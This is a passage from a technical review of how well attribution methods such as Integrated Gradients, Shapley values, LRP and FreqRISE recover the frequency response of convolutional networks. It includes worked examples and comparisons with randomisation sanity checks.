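A_i × ∂/∂A_i [σ/√(2π)] = A_i² / (2σ√(2π)).

The factor multiplying A_i² is the same for every tone, so IG divides the output among the tones in proportion to their power after the filter. If all the input tones have the same amplitude, the map has the shape of the squared gain, and a gain of 0.1 appears as 0.01 relative to a gain of 1.

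SmoothGrad with very large noise gives the squared gain for the same reason: something other than the tone controls the gate.

An experimenter could use this result to test a filter with a broadband signal instead of a sweep. The square root of the scores from a single map would then recover the shape of the gain curve, apart from sampling fluctuations. But the right conversion depends on the signal, because scores are proportional to the gain for pure tones and to its square for dense mixtures. For the weak tone beside a single strong one, the squared-gain formula would predict 0.0028 instead of 0.0016, because the sum of two such unequal tones is far from normally distributed.

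### What a mixture reveals about a method

Methods that agree on every pure tone can disagree on a mixture of two tones, even when both have an input amplitude of 1 and the gains are 1 and 0.1. The mixture gives an output of 0.3191, while the tones alone give 0.3183 and 0.0318.

| Method | Tone with gain 1 | Tone with gain 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, gradient times input | 0.3175 | 0.0016 | 0.3191 |
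| Shapley values | 0.3028 | 0.0163 | 0.3191 |
| Occlusion | 0.2873 | 0.0008 | 0.2881 |
| Division by input power | 0.1596 | 0.1596 | 0.3191 |

The last row is the trivial explainer, which splits the credit evenly although the filter has almost removed one of the tones.

IG and Shapley values for the weak tone differ by a factor of ten, even though both methods are complete and assign zero to absent frequencies. IG raises the two tones together from silence, so the strong tone is always ten times larger after the filter and controls the gate throughout. The Shapley value averages the weak tone's contribution when it is added first (its full 0.0318) and when it is added second (only 0.0008). Neither result follows from the weights alone, because each depends on how the method divides credit for a joint effect. The Shapley value is closer to the gain curve here, but it still implies a gain of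 0.051 instead of 0.1.

FreqRISE separates the weak tone from absent frequencies less well. With its usual masking probability of one half, the weak tone would score 0.175 and every absent frequency 0.167, because half the masked signals contain the strong tone in either case.

### A trained network that detects frequencies

Vielhaben and colleagues tested attribution on signals with several frequencies, using a trained network instead of a known filter. Each signal has 2,560 samples and is a sum of noise and sinusoids with random phases, all completing fewer than 60 cycles in the window. The network has to identify which of four target frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles) are present, so there are 16 possible answers, including none. Brüsch and colleagues, who later used the same design, describe signals of 10 to 50 sinusoids of equal amplitude, so most of the sinusoids in each signal are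 not targets.

The network has two hidden layers with ReLUs and takes the raw samples as input. Vielhaben and colleagues trained it on a million signals, once with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and once with 0.8. It reached an accuracy of 99.9% on the low-noise task and 99.7% on the noisy one. They then explained 1,000 test signals with LRP, IG, gradient times input and sensitivity, which uses only the gradient. Their localisation score is

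λ = (sum of the scores of the target frequencies) / (sum of all positive scores).

A value of 1 means that all the positive relevance falls on the targets. On a noise-free signal with 30 equal tones, two of which are targets, the trivial explainer would score only 0.07.

Vielhaben and colleagues also repeated the test in the time-frequency domain, dividing the signal into consecutive short windows and transforming each separately. The table gives the mean scores.

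| Explanation domain | LRP, IG, gradient times input: low noise | Sensitivity: low noise | LRP, IG, gradient times input: high noise | Sensitivity: high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, whole signal | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Windows of 1,280 samples | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Windows of 640 samples | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Windows of 256 samples | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

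Sensitivity does much worse than the other methods in the frequency domain. Vielhaben and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it measures local effects instead of each feature's overall contribution.

The drop from 0.94 to 0.80 comes from frequencies that contain only noise. When Vielhaben and colleagues left out the scores above 60 cycles, the gap between the two tasks disappeared. At each frequency, noise has only about a thousandth of the power of a sinusoid of amplitude 1, but more than 1,200 frequencies lie above 60 cycles. The score also counts only positive relevance in its denominator, so small positive and negative relevance values on the noise cannot cancel.

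Short windows blur the frequencies. A window of 256 samples is a tenth of the signal, so a target with 5 cycles in the whole signal completes only half a cycle in the window, and its energy leaks into neighbouring bins. The tones last for the whole signal, so the better time resolution brings no benefit. Sensitivity keeps the same score at every width and outscores the other methods at the shortest. Vielhaben and colleagues explain this by saying that sensitivity depends only on the gradient and the weights of the inverse transform, which they say are the same for every window shift. That explanation seems incomplete, because the gradient for one window's coefficients is the transform of a short piece of the full gradient, which would normally blur too.

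### Why three methods tie

Vielhaben and colleagues argue that LRP, IG and gradient times input score equally because the trained network has only two hidden layers. In their view, this makes it only slightly nonlinear, so the methods agree as they would on a linear model. But the three methods also agree on the sinusoidal test network, which is nonlinear and has no biases. Small biases in the trained network could therefore explain the equal scores just as well.

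The tie does not hold when the network changes. Brüsch and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 100,000 signals from the same design. For a signal with k target frequencies, they measured what share of the k highest-scoring frequencies were targets. After training with little noise, IG and LRP both scored 99.1%. After training with strong noise, IG scored 52.4% and LRP 63.8%. FreqRISE scored 100% on both networks.

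The test signals contained no noise, and both networks classified all of them correctly. The drop must therefore come from what the network learned during noisy training. FreqRISE's perfect score suggests that the network trained with noise still relied mainly on the targets, so a weakness in the other two methods is the more likely explanation. This is not conclusive, because FreqRISE evaluates the network on signals missing about half their frequencies, and the network may behave differently on those signals.

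A more recent comparison by Frehr and colleagues also favours masks over LRP, but it favours their learned masks rather than FreqRISE. On dual-tone telephone signals with added spurious tones, the learned masks highlighted the spurious tones less often than either LRP or FreqRISE did.

### Target frequencies and filter gain

The correct answer in these experiments is a set of frequencies defined by the task, rather than a gain calculated from the filter's weights as in the sinusoidal test. The fully connected network of Vielhaben and colleagues has no convolutional filter, so there is no gain curve to compare its maps with.

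Their reference also depends on an assumption about what the network learned. They argue that since accuracy is close to 100% on such a simple task, positive relevance should fall only on the targets present. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a signal containing only the targets with 5 and 16 cycles gets its label partly from the absence of the other two. With a zero baseline and no noise, IG cannot assign any score to those missing frequencies.

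*CENDRe* (2026) states that a synthetic benchmark is informative only if how the data were built strongly predicts the model's behaviour. Its frequency benchmark inserts five sinusoidal peaks into bands such as 70 to 75 Hz. It uses only single-channel signals because, it argues, a convolutional network given several channels would be too likely to learn local waveform shapes instead of the intended bands.

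The two kinds of reference can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Suppose the task's only target is the tone with gain 1 in the two-tone example. IG assigns 99.5% of its positive relevance to that tone, and Shapley values assign 94.9%. A map that matched the two gains exactly, 1 and 0.1, would assign it only 90.9%. That map would get the lowest localisation score of the three, although it would be the only one to give the filter's response correctly.

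## Does the test work on learned filters and deeper networks?

The formula for a filter's gain is the same whether its weights are learned or set by hand. In both cases, frequency-domain IG returns ab/π for a pure tone if the network has one convolutional layer, no bias, a ReLU and average pooling. Most trained networks also have biases, many channels, strides and several layers, and each of these weakens the link between the score and the gain of any one filter. Calculations below without a cited source follow from the definitions.

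### Trained and untrained filters

The formula also holds for random weights, as in the untrained two-tap filter that separated tones near 3, 5 and 10 Hz. Suppose the sampling rate is 32 samples a second and the random weights are 0.6 and −0.2. The gains at the three frequencies are then 0.448, 0.516 and 0.701, so the network outputs 0.143, 0.164 and 0.223, and two thresholds can separate the classes. Frequency-domain IG would match the filter at all three frequencies although the network has learned nothing, so such a match is not evidence of learning.

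A trained filter may still resemble its random starting point. In *DC is all you need*, Kechris and colleagues tracked how far the weights of small networks moved from their initial values. They concluded that the constant component created by the ReLU helps a network find a solution close to its initial weights.

Researchers who want to know what a filter has learned usually compute its gain directly from the weights, and none of the examples below needs an attribution method. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) computes the gains for the first layer of a speech recogniser and finds band-pass filters similar to a Gammatone filterbank, a standard model of how the inner ear separates frequencies. *SincDPNet* (2026), a network that recognises bathroom activities from sound, restricts its first-layer filters to a band-pass shape, so their frequency ranges can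 be read off in hertz. These filters cover low and middle frequencies densely and high ones sparsely. *Learning Where to Split* (2026) reports that 923 of the 1,025 learned filter pairs in an audio separation model respond most strongly below 1 kHz, although the sampling rate allows frequencies up to 22.05 kHz.

### A learned bias

If a layer has a learned bias β and the filtered wave has amplitude A, the ReLU passes the part of each cycle in which A cos u + β is positive. When |β| is smaller than A, this part runs from −u₀ to u₀, where u₀ = arccos(−β/A), and the mean output is

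(1/2π) ∫ (A cos u + β) du = (1/π) × [√(A² − β²) + β arccos(−β/A)].

With β = −0.5 and A = 1, this is the output of 0.109 given earlier for a layer that subtracts 0.5.

A positive bias has the same effect on the score. With β = +0.5, the network outputs 0.609 for the wave of amplitude 1 and 0.5 for silence. IG distributes the difference, which is again 0.109. The scores for the positive and negative biases agree at every amplitude because ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v. With a positive bias, a weak wave never brings the ReLU's input below zero, so its crests and troughs cancel and its score is zero.

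The table shows the gains an experimenter would estimate for the two-tap average by multiplying each score by π, ignoring sampling errors.

| Frequency | True gain | Estimate with a bias of 0.5 or −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.981 | 0.326 |
| 4 Hz | 0.707 | 0.107 |
| 5 Hz | 0.556 | 0.017 |
| 6 Hz | 0.383 | 0 |

The bias makes a gentle low-pass filter look like a steep one that blocks everything above about 5.3 Hz. Larger input amplitudes reduce the problem, since the score is then close to A/π − |β|/2. Testing each frequency at two amplitudes removes most of the bias's effect, because the gain is approximately π times the difference in scores divided by the difference in input amplitude. With amplitudes of 10 and 20 and a bias of −0.5, this estimate is 0.999 for a true gain of 1 and 0.094 for a true gain of 0.1.

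With a bias, the result also depends on the number of integration steps. For β = −0.5 and A = 1, one step gives 0.276, ten steps give 0.119 and a hundred give 0.110.

A network can still have a bias after the convolutional layer's own bias is removed. Batch normalisation, often placed between the convolution and the ReLU, subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and usually applies a learned scale and shift, as Watanabe and Wolf (2020) explain in *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU*. These numbers are fixed after training, so the layer multiplies the filter by a constant and adds a bias. A constant added after the pooling is harmless because it cancels when IG subtracts the output for silence.

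### Several channels

A classifier usually combines its pooled channels with learned weights, some of them negative. If channel i has gain b_i and output weight c_i, and there are no biases before the ReLUs, the score for a tone of amplitude a is

(a/π) × Σ c_i b_i.

Multiplying it by π/a gives a signed mixture of gain curves. If the output is the difference filter's channel minus the average filter's channel, the mixture is −0.786 at 1 Hz, zero at 4 Hz and 1 at 8 Hz. Each filter passes 4 Hz with a gain of 0.707, but a reader might conclude from the zero that the network blocks that frequency.

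Adding the two channels instead gives 1.176 at 1 Hz, 1.414 at 4 Hz and 1 at 8 Hz, so the network appears to respond most strongly to the middle frequencies. Neither filter does this, and their weights sum to (1, 0), a filter that passes every signal unchanged. The peak arises because each channel has its own ReLU, so the network adds the amplitudes of the two filtered waves regardless of their phases.

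A single attribution curve that combines several filters cannot be separated into their individual frequency responses. The problem is worse when the filters are similar, as in *Learning Where to Split*, where the magnitude responses of pairs of filters have a mean cosine similarity of 0.732 (1 means that the curves have the same shape). Testing each channel separately, as Kechris and colleagues did with their two filters, avoids the mixture.

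### Strides

A layer with a stride of 2 computes only every second output sample, which saves work but halves the sampling rate. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) describes such layers as a bank of filters followed by downsampling, which can cause aliasing.

In the running example, a stride of 2 leaves 8 samples a second. At that rate, a 7 Hz tone has the same samples as a 1 Hz tone, apart from its phase. The average filter removes most of the 7 Hz tone before the stride, with a gain of 0.195. The difference filter passes it with a gain of 0.981, so every later layer would receive it as a strong 1 Hz wave.

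The sinusoidal test may not detect this. Pooling the rectified samples gives about ab/π whether the wave appears at 7 Hz or 1 Hz, and IG assigns the attribution to the frequency in the input. A network can therefore return the correct gain at both frequencies even if it cannot distinguish them. The problem appears when the input contains both tones. After the average filter and the stride, 1 Hz and 7 Hz tones of amplitude 1 merge into one wave whose amplitude is between 0.786 and 1.176, depending on their phases.

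A strided layer also has no frequency response, strictly speaking, because it is not time-invariant. For a 4 Hz tone, the samples after the average filter are 0.707, 0, −0.707 and 0. If the layer keeps the first and third of every four samples, the mean after the ReLU is 0.354. If the input shifts by one sample, the layer keeps only the zeros and the mean is 0. The predicted value is 0.225. At 4.25 Hz, the remaining samples fall on 32 different points of the wave, and the output stays within about 0.3% of the prediction.

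*Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (2026) finds this kind of collision in several leading audio encoders and argues that the failures can be predicted from the architecture before training. Detecting a collision requires knowing the true frequencies in the signal, so collision rates on real recordings may differ from the measured ones.

### Harmonics in deeper networks

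A second convolutional layer receives a rectified wave instead of a sinusoid. The Fourier series of a cosine after a ReLU is

ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + ½ cos u + (2/3π) cos 2u − (2/15π) cos 4u + (2/35π) cos 6u − …

The ReLU adds a constant, halves the amplitude of the original oscillation and creates new oscillations, called harmonics, at even multiples of the original frequency. Watanabe and Wolf observed this pattern in a sine wave with 4 cycles in a window of 100 samples. After the ReLU, its spectrum had a constant, a weaker component at 4 cycles and new ones at 8, 16 and 24.

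Suppose a 4 Hz tone of amplitude 1 passes through a ReLU and then a filter that passes only 8 Hz, with a gain of 1. The sampling rate is high enough to prevent aliasing. The 8 Hz harmonic has amplitude 2/(3π) = 0.212, so a second ReLU and average pooling give an output of 0.212/π = 0.068. The input contains only 4 Hz, so IG assigns the entire output to 4 Hz, where the filter's gain is zero.

| Probe | Harmonic at 8 Hz | Its amplitude | Output and IG score |
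|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Hz | the tone itself | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| 4 Hz | 2nd multiple | 0.212 | 0.068 |
| 3 Hz | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 Hz | 4th multiple | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| 1 Hz | 8th multiple | 0.010 | 0.003 |

These scores are correct, because removing the 4 Hz tone would remove the output. They show which input frequencies drive the network, while the second filter's gain shows which frequencies it passes among those that reach it.

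Multiplying the gains of successive filters does not give the right curve either. In a stack of layers that each apply the two-tap average and a ReLU, no value is negative after the first ReLU. Averaging keeps the values nonnegative, so the later ReLUs change nothing. Averaging also preserves the mean, so the output is ab/π at any depth, where b is the gain of the first filter alone. At 4 Hz, the predicted output is 0.225 for both one layer and ten, whereas using the product of all ten gains as b would give 0.010.

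With two difference filters, the result depends on both layers but still differs from the product of the gains. At 1 Hz that product is 0.012, and the network outputs about 0.006.

Kechris and colleagues compared stacks of this kind in a simulation. Repeated differencing with ReLUs spread the signal over the whole available spectrum, while repeated averaging kept it within the filter's range. They then examined a trained network that estimates heart rate. It has three blocks, each with three convolutional layers followed by pooling. They plotted the spectra of 16 channels after the third and sixth convolutional layers. By the third layer, the network had added a constant component and components at multiples of the heart rate. Average pooling then removed the higher multiples but left the constant.

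Their paper also states that the contributions of higher frequencies shrink exponentially. The exact series for one tone falls more slowly, and its amplitude drops by a factor of about four each time the frequency doubles. The second harmonic has amplitude 0.212 and the sixteenth 0.0025, so the paper is still right that the highest harmonics are weak in practice.

Harmonics above half the sampling rate fold back to lower frequencies. At 16 samples a second, a 6 Hz tone creates a harmonic at 12 Hz, which appears at 4 Hz. A second filter that passes only 4 Hz would therefore respond to a 6 Hz input. In audio, listeners can sometimes hear this folding, called aliasing. Carson, Wright and Bilbao (2025), in *Anti-aliasing of neural distortion effects via model fine tuning*, study networks that imitate guitar distortion, where the harmonics are wanted but the folded components are not. They fine-tuned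 copies of the trained networks to suppress the folded components, which in most cases reduced aliasing more than running the network at twice the sampling rate.

*Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to raise the sampling rate before the activation, then filter out the excess frequencies and return to the original rate. This would also improve the sinusoidal test on a single layer. Doubling the rate just before the ReLU would narrow the range of outputs for the 4 Hz tone with the average filter from 0.177–0.250 to 0.213–0.231.

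### What to compare a deep network with

In a deep network, an experimenter can compare the attributions with the gain of one filter or with the network's own output at each frequency, but neither reference works well. The filter's gain is independent of the attributions, but the example with the 8 Hz filter shows that it is the wrong target. The correct target is the network's output, which any method with completeness and missingness must match, regardless of the network's depth.

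Cutting the network after its first ReLU gives the test an independent reference again, because the gains of the pooled first-layer channels are known. The test then provides no information about the later layers.

Even without attributions, the output from a frequency sweep still provides information about the network. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) uses such a sweep on models trained to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice. The experiment feeds each model striped patterns with sinusoidal brightness, varies their orientation, phase, spatial frequency and contrast, and records 108 output features. A feature's preferred frequency is the one that produces the strongest response. Contrast, which corresponds to amplitude, has its own response curve. A nonlinear network needs this separate curve because its output may not grow in proportion to the input.

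Noise can replace the sweep as the test input. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) feeds Gaussian noise into a trained network for magnetic brain recordings and measures the spectrum of each filter's output. The filters have only two weights each. Those in early layers respond to a broad range of frequencies, and deeper ones are more selective, mostly for frequencies below 20 Hz. The study distinguishes this measurement from one that disturbs the input's frequencies to find which ones the filters are sensitive to. In the two-layer example, the output spectrum would show a response only at 8 Hz, while disturbing the input would also reveal a sensitivity to 4 Hz.

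Knowing the task does not provide the missing reference either. In *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to recognise city sounds, one on raw waveforms and the other on spectrograms. Their test accuracies were similar, at 55% and 54%, but the most relevant frequency band for drilling was centred at 1,414 Hz in the waveform network and 528 Hz in the spectrogram network. For car horns, the centres were 791 Hz and 201 Hz. Both networks' maps could be correct, since the networks may have learned different cues.

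### Deletion and insertion on the heart-rate network

For trained networks, Kechris and colleagues replaced gain curves with tests that alter the input. Deleting the top 3% of frequency bins changed the heart-rate network's estimate far more than deleting the top 3% of time points. They also ran the reverse test, insertion, which keeps only the highest-scoring features and deletes the rest. The table shows the average distance from the original estimate over 15 people, in beats per minute, so lower is better.

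| Share of features kept | Frequency-domain IG | Time-domain IG | Random frequency bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | 37.98 | 94.58 | 123.71 |
| 25% | 20.08 | 57.27 | 100.39 |
| 50% | 9.86 | 58.61 | 66.67 |

Frequency-domain IG clearly ranks bins better than chance, but using only the top 3% of bins gives an error of 38 beats per minute, so a few bins do not reproduce the network's estimate. The random comparison uses only frequency bins, so it gives no baseline for the time points.

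The experiment also leaves out a more important comparison, which is ranking the bins by amplitude. A clean pulse concentrates its power at the heart rate and twice that rate, so deleting the strongest bins might change the estimate just as much. The trivial explainer, which divides the output by input power, would rank the bins in the same order. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much information the gradients add beyond the recording's spectrum.

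Two recordings give some evidence that the gradients matter. In the first, the network's estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, and the largest scores were at the heart rate and twice the heart rate. In the second, the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, and the high scores were at frequencies unrelated to the heart. Kechris and colleagues suggest using the maps to separate trustworthy estimates from spurious ones. Two examples are too few to show how often this would work, and strong interference can also suppress the score of a weaker pulse, as it does with two tones.

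### Virtual inspection layers and the AudioMNIST scores

The other quantitative evidence comes from AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings of 60 people speaking the digits 0 to 9. Kechris and colleagues use it to compare their method with the virtual inspection layer of Vielhaben and colleagues, which places a Fourier transform and its inverse in front of a trained network. The two cancel, so the network's output stays the same, but an attribution method can score the Fourier coefficients between them.

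Kechris and colleagues derive that the two approaches are equivalent for IG. The inverse transform is linear, so a straight path between two sets of coefficients corresponds to a straight path between two signals. At each point on the path, the slope for a coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the slopes for the samples. IG averages the slopes over the path, so the same weighted sum relates the averages.

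Their results table nevertheless lists different scores for the two. Each score is the area under the curve of the network's probability for the correct class as they delete the highest-ranked features, so lower is better.

| Method | Digit, frequency | Speaker's gender, frequency |
|---|---|---|
| FreqRISE | 0.160 | 0.416 |
| LRP with an inspection layer | 0.205 | 0.431 |
| IG with an inspection layer | 0.252 | 0.428 |
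| Frequency-domain IG | 0.19 | 0.446 |

Only the last row comes from their own runs, and the others come from a paper on FreqRISE. An early version of that work, *Explaining time series models using frequency masking* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024), reported almost the same values for IG, 0.251 and 0.428.

If the derivation is correct, the difference of 0.062 on digits cannot reflect the quality of the method. It may come from a separately trained network, different test recordings or other settings. On gender, the newer figure is worse by 0.018, so neither version scores consistently better. The difference on digits is about twice the gap between frequency-domain IG and FreqRISE, and four times the gap between frequency-domain IG and LRP, so the table cannot support a ranking of these methods.

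One possible cause is that Brüsch and colleagues pad each recording with zeros to 8,000 samples. Converting time scores to frequency scores loses the slopes at those zeros, whereas running IG directly on the coefficients keeps them. The two methods can then give individual bins different scores with the same sum, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. Vielhaben and colleagues ran IG directly on the coefficients. If Brüsch and colleagues did too, this explanation fails and the two rows describe the same calculation.

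The advantage of the frequency domain also depends on the method. When Vielhaben and colleagues tested LRP on the same recordings, it scored 0.28 on deletion in both the time and frequency domains. On insertion, where higher is better in their version, it scored 0.73 in the time domain and 0.66 in the frequency domain. They warn against comparing domains this way, because setting features to zero creates artificial signals whose artefacts may differ between domains.

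Frehr and colleagues found a related problem in a network that classifies sleep stages with 80% accuracy. When they rebuilt recordings from only the features FreqRISE ranked highest, the average probability of the correct class rose to 0.95, which is higher than the network's accuracy on complete recordings would justify. A good insertion score therefore may not mean that a map explains the original prediction.

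A stronger check is to plant a known cue in the training data. Vielhaben and colleagues added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every spoken zero in a training set and to no other digit. The trained network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whichever digit the person had said, which confirmed that it used the noise. For one spoken zero, LRP assigned most of the relevance to frequencies between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise lay. For a network trained without added noise, LRP highlighted the voice's fundamental frequency and its multiples.

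## How does the test compare with randomising a network's weights?

The sinusoidal test needs a model with a known response, which rules out most networks in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a check in 2018 that works on any network. The experimenter replaces the learned weights with random ones, makes a new attribution map for the same input and compares it with the original. If the maps are alike, the method is not explaining what the network learned. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, lists this check separately from the "white box check", which compares an explanation with the known reasoning of a transparent model, as the sinusoidal test does.

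### The two checks of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down to the first layer, so each step destroys more of what the network learned. Independent randomisation randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

Their second check randomises the labels instead of the weights. They trained a network on shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A network can only memorise shuffled labels, so a method that gives the same maps for both networks does not explain any relation between images and labels. The network in the sinusoidal test has hand-set weights and no training data, so that test has no equivalent of this check.

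They tested Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and two kinds of smaller network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. They used four similarity measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores, one using signed scores and the other their absolute values. The others were SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions. As a calibration, they compared real maps with Gaussian noise, and no average similarity exceeded 0.005.

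The gradient and GradCAM, which weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, passed both checks. Guided BackProp failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were random. On an X-ray from a bone-age task, its maps for a trained network and a random one were virtually indistinguishable.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input's shape persists even when the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying an image by random vectors, which left its structure visible.

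### Shared zeros and similarity measures

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier workshop version of this work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, IG gives these pixels a score of zero in every network, so any two IG maps agree there. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero.

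When they left out the black pixels, the correlation ignoring signs fell to about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the input factor, because multiplying an image by two random vectors gives products that correlate at 0.424 on average. They also noted that the sum of the IG scores approached zero as the weights became random, because the network's score for the original label fell.

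Shared zeros have an even larger effect on frequency-domain IG for a pure tone. At 1 Hz, the maps for the two-tap average and the two-tap difference differ only in the height of their single peak. This height doesn't affect correlation, so the maps' rank and ordinary correlations are both exactly 1. The method would therefore fail a randomisation check based on either measure, on the same inputs for which it passes the sinusoidal test.

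The choice of measure still affects recent results. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a type of map whose cosine similarity with the original was 0.963 after full randomisation, but the rank correlation was negative and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine alone suggests that the map does not depend on the weights, but the other two measures suggest that it does. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applied cascading randomisation to maps over wavelet coefficients, which describe both position and scale, and found that the rank correlation fell as more layers became random. Randomisation can therefore work as a check in a transform domain, but a pure tone is an unusually poor input for this check.

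### Why edges appear in a one-layer network

To explain the outlines, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and sum pooling. It is almost the test network of Kechris and colleagues, except that it takes images and adds up the outputs instead of averaging them. Let y_ij be the filtered value at pixel (i, j), and let the gate a_ij be 1 where y_ij is zero or positive and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine filtered values, and each contribution reaches the output only if its gate is open. The gradient is therefore

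∂f/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl, with k and l running from −1 to 1.

For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the nine gates around it. Nine gates have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, so the map can contain at most 512 different values, however detailed the image.

In a uniform region of brightness c, every filtered value is c times the sum of the weights. The gates there are all open if that sum is positive and all closed if it is negative, so the gradient equals the sum or zero, whatever the brightness. Near an edge, some gates may differ from their neighbours, which changes the gradient.

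This example applies the formula to an image with identical rows, so only the horizontal direction matters. The brightness is 1 on the left and 4 on the right, and both sides continue beyond the columns in the table. The filter adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
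| Filtered value | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The gradient is 1 in both uniform regions and differs only in the three columns around the edge. IG multiplies the gradient by the brightness, so its map shows the bright side of the image as well as the edge.

The gradient does not show every edge. If the right side had a brightness below 2, the filtered value in column 3 would stay positive, so every gate would be open and the gradient would be 1 everywhere. A filter with only positive weights never marks an edge in an image with only positive pixel values. Edge detection therefore depends on the filter and the contrast as well as the convolutional structure.

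### Is frequency-domain IG more faithful?

Kechris and colleagues contrast this edge detection with their own result for sinusoids, from which they conclude that frequency-domain IG is faithful to the network. However, the two results differ in more than the domain. The 2018 analysis describes where the scores fall on images with edges, while the sinusoidal result gives the size of a single score for pure tones. That score is also the total of the time-domain map.

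Running both versions of IG on both kinds of input separates the effect of the domain from the effect of the input. In the 64-sample example, let the signal be 1 for the first two seconds and 4 for the next two. It steps up in the middle and, because the window wraps around, steps down at the boundary. The definitions give the following results for the network with a ReLU and average pooling.

| Input and filter | Time-domain IG | Frequency-domain IG | Total of either map |
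|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz cosine, difference | Eight samples, at the crests and troughs | One peak, at 1 Hz | 0.0625 |
| Edge signal, difference | Two samples, beside the upward edge | 16 equal peaks, from 0.25 to 7.75 Hz | 0.0234 |
| Edge signal, average | A scaled copy of the input | One peak, at zero frequency | 2.5 |

The difference filter outputs 1.5 at the edge signal's upward edge, −1.5 at its downward edge and zero everywhere else. Time-domain IG gives −0.0078 to the last sample before the upward edge and 0.0313 to the first sample after it, so it acts as an edge detector. Frequency-domain IG gives 0.00146 to each of the 16 frequencies that make up the edges, although the filter's gain rises from 0.049 to 0.999 over that range. Multiplying each score by π and dividing by that frequency's amplitude in the input, as in the sinusoidal test, gives a curve of the right shape, but the estimates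 are about a twentieth of the true gains.

The average filter gives an even less informative frequency map. Every filtered sample is positive, so every gate is open and the network returns the signal's mean. Frequency-domain IG assigns the whole output to zero frequency and nothing to the other 16 frequencies, whatever their gains. The same would happen with any signal that stays positive after filtering.

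The time map for the edge signal also depends on the slope the code assigns to the ReLU at zero. The difference filter returns exactly zero in the flat parts of the signal, and the ReLU's slope is undefined at zero. The 2018 formula uses a slope of 1 there, while PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0. With a slope of 1, the time map would mark the downward edge instead of the upward one, but the frequency map would not change.

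These calculations do not support the contrast with the 2018 result, because changing the domain does not make IG recover the filter on a signal with edges.

### Noise and surviving structure

Low similarity after randomisation does not always mean that an explanation is good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the check with an occlusion test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The occlusion test replaces the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided BackProp and several variants of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and IG, but Guided BackProp did worse than those three in the randomisation check.

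One cause is noise. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Statistically independent noise has an expected covariance of zero, so the second factor is close to zero whenever the maps vary much more than C₂. A method that returned pure noise would therefore score almost perfectly. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave partly like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

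The other cause is the order of randomisation. If the lower layers ignore part of an image, randomising the upper layers cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful map has to keep that part at zero. Similarly, if both filters in the sinusoidal test network block a frequency, that frequency scores zero for any weights on the two channels.

Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential after the weights above them are randomised. Binder and colleagues calculated how likely a group of weak inputs to a neuron is to contribute as much as a group of strong ones when the weights are random. For groups of equal size, with every strong activation at least 10 times as large as any weak one, their formula gives about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one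 late layer of the image network ResNet-34, the network's outputs for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little.

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the check only to establish whether a map changes, not to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that occlusion is also imperfect, because it creates implausible images.

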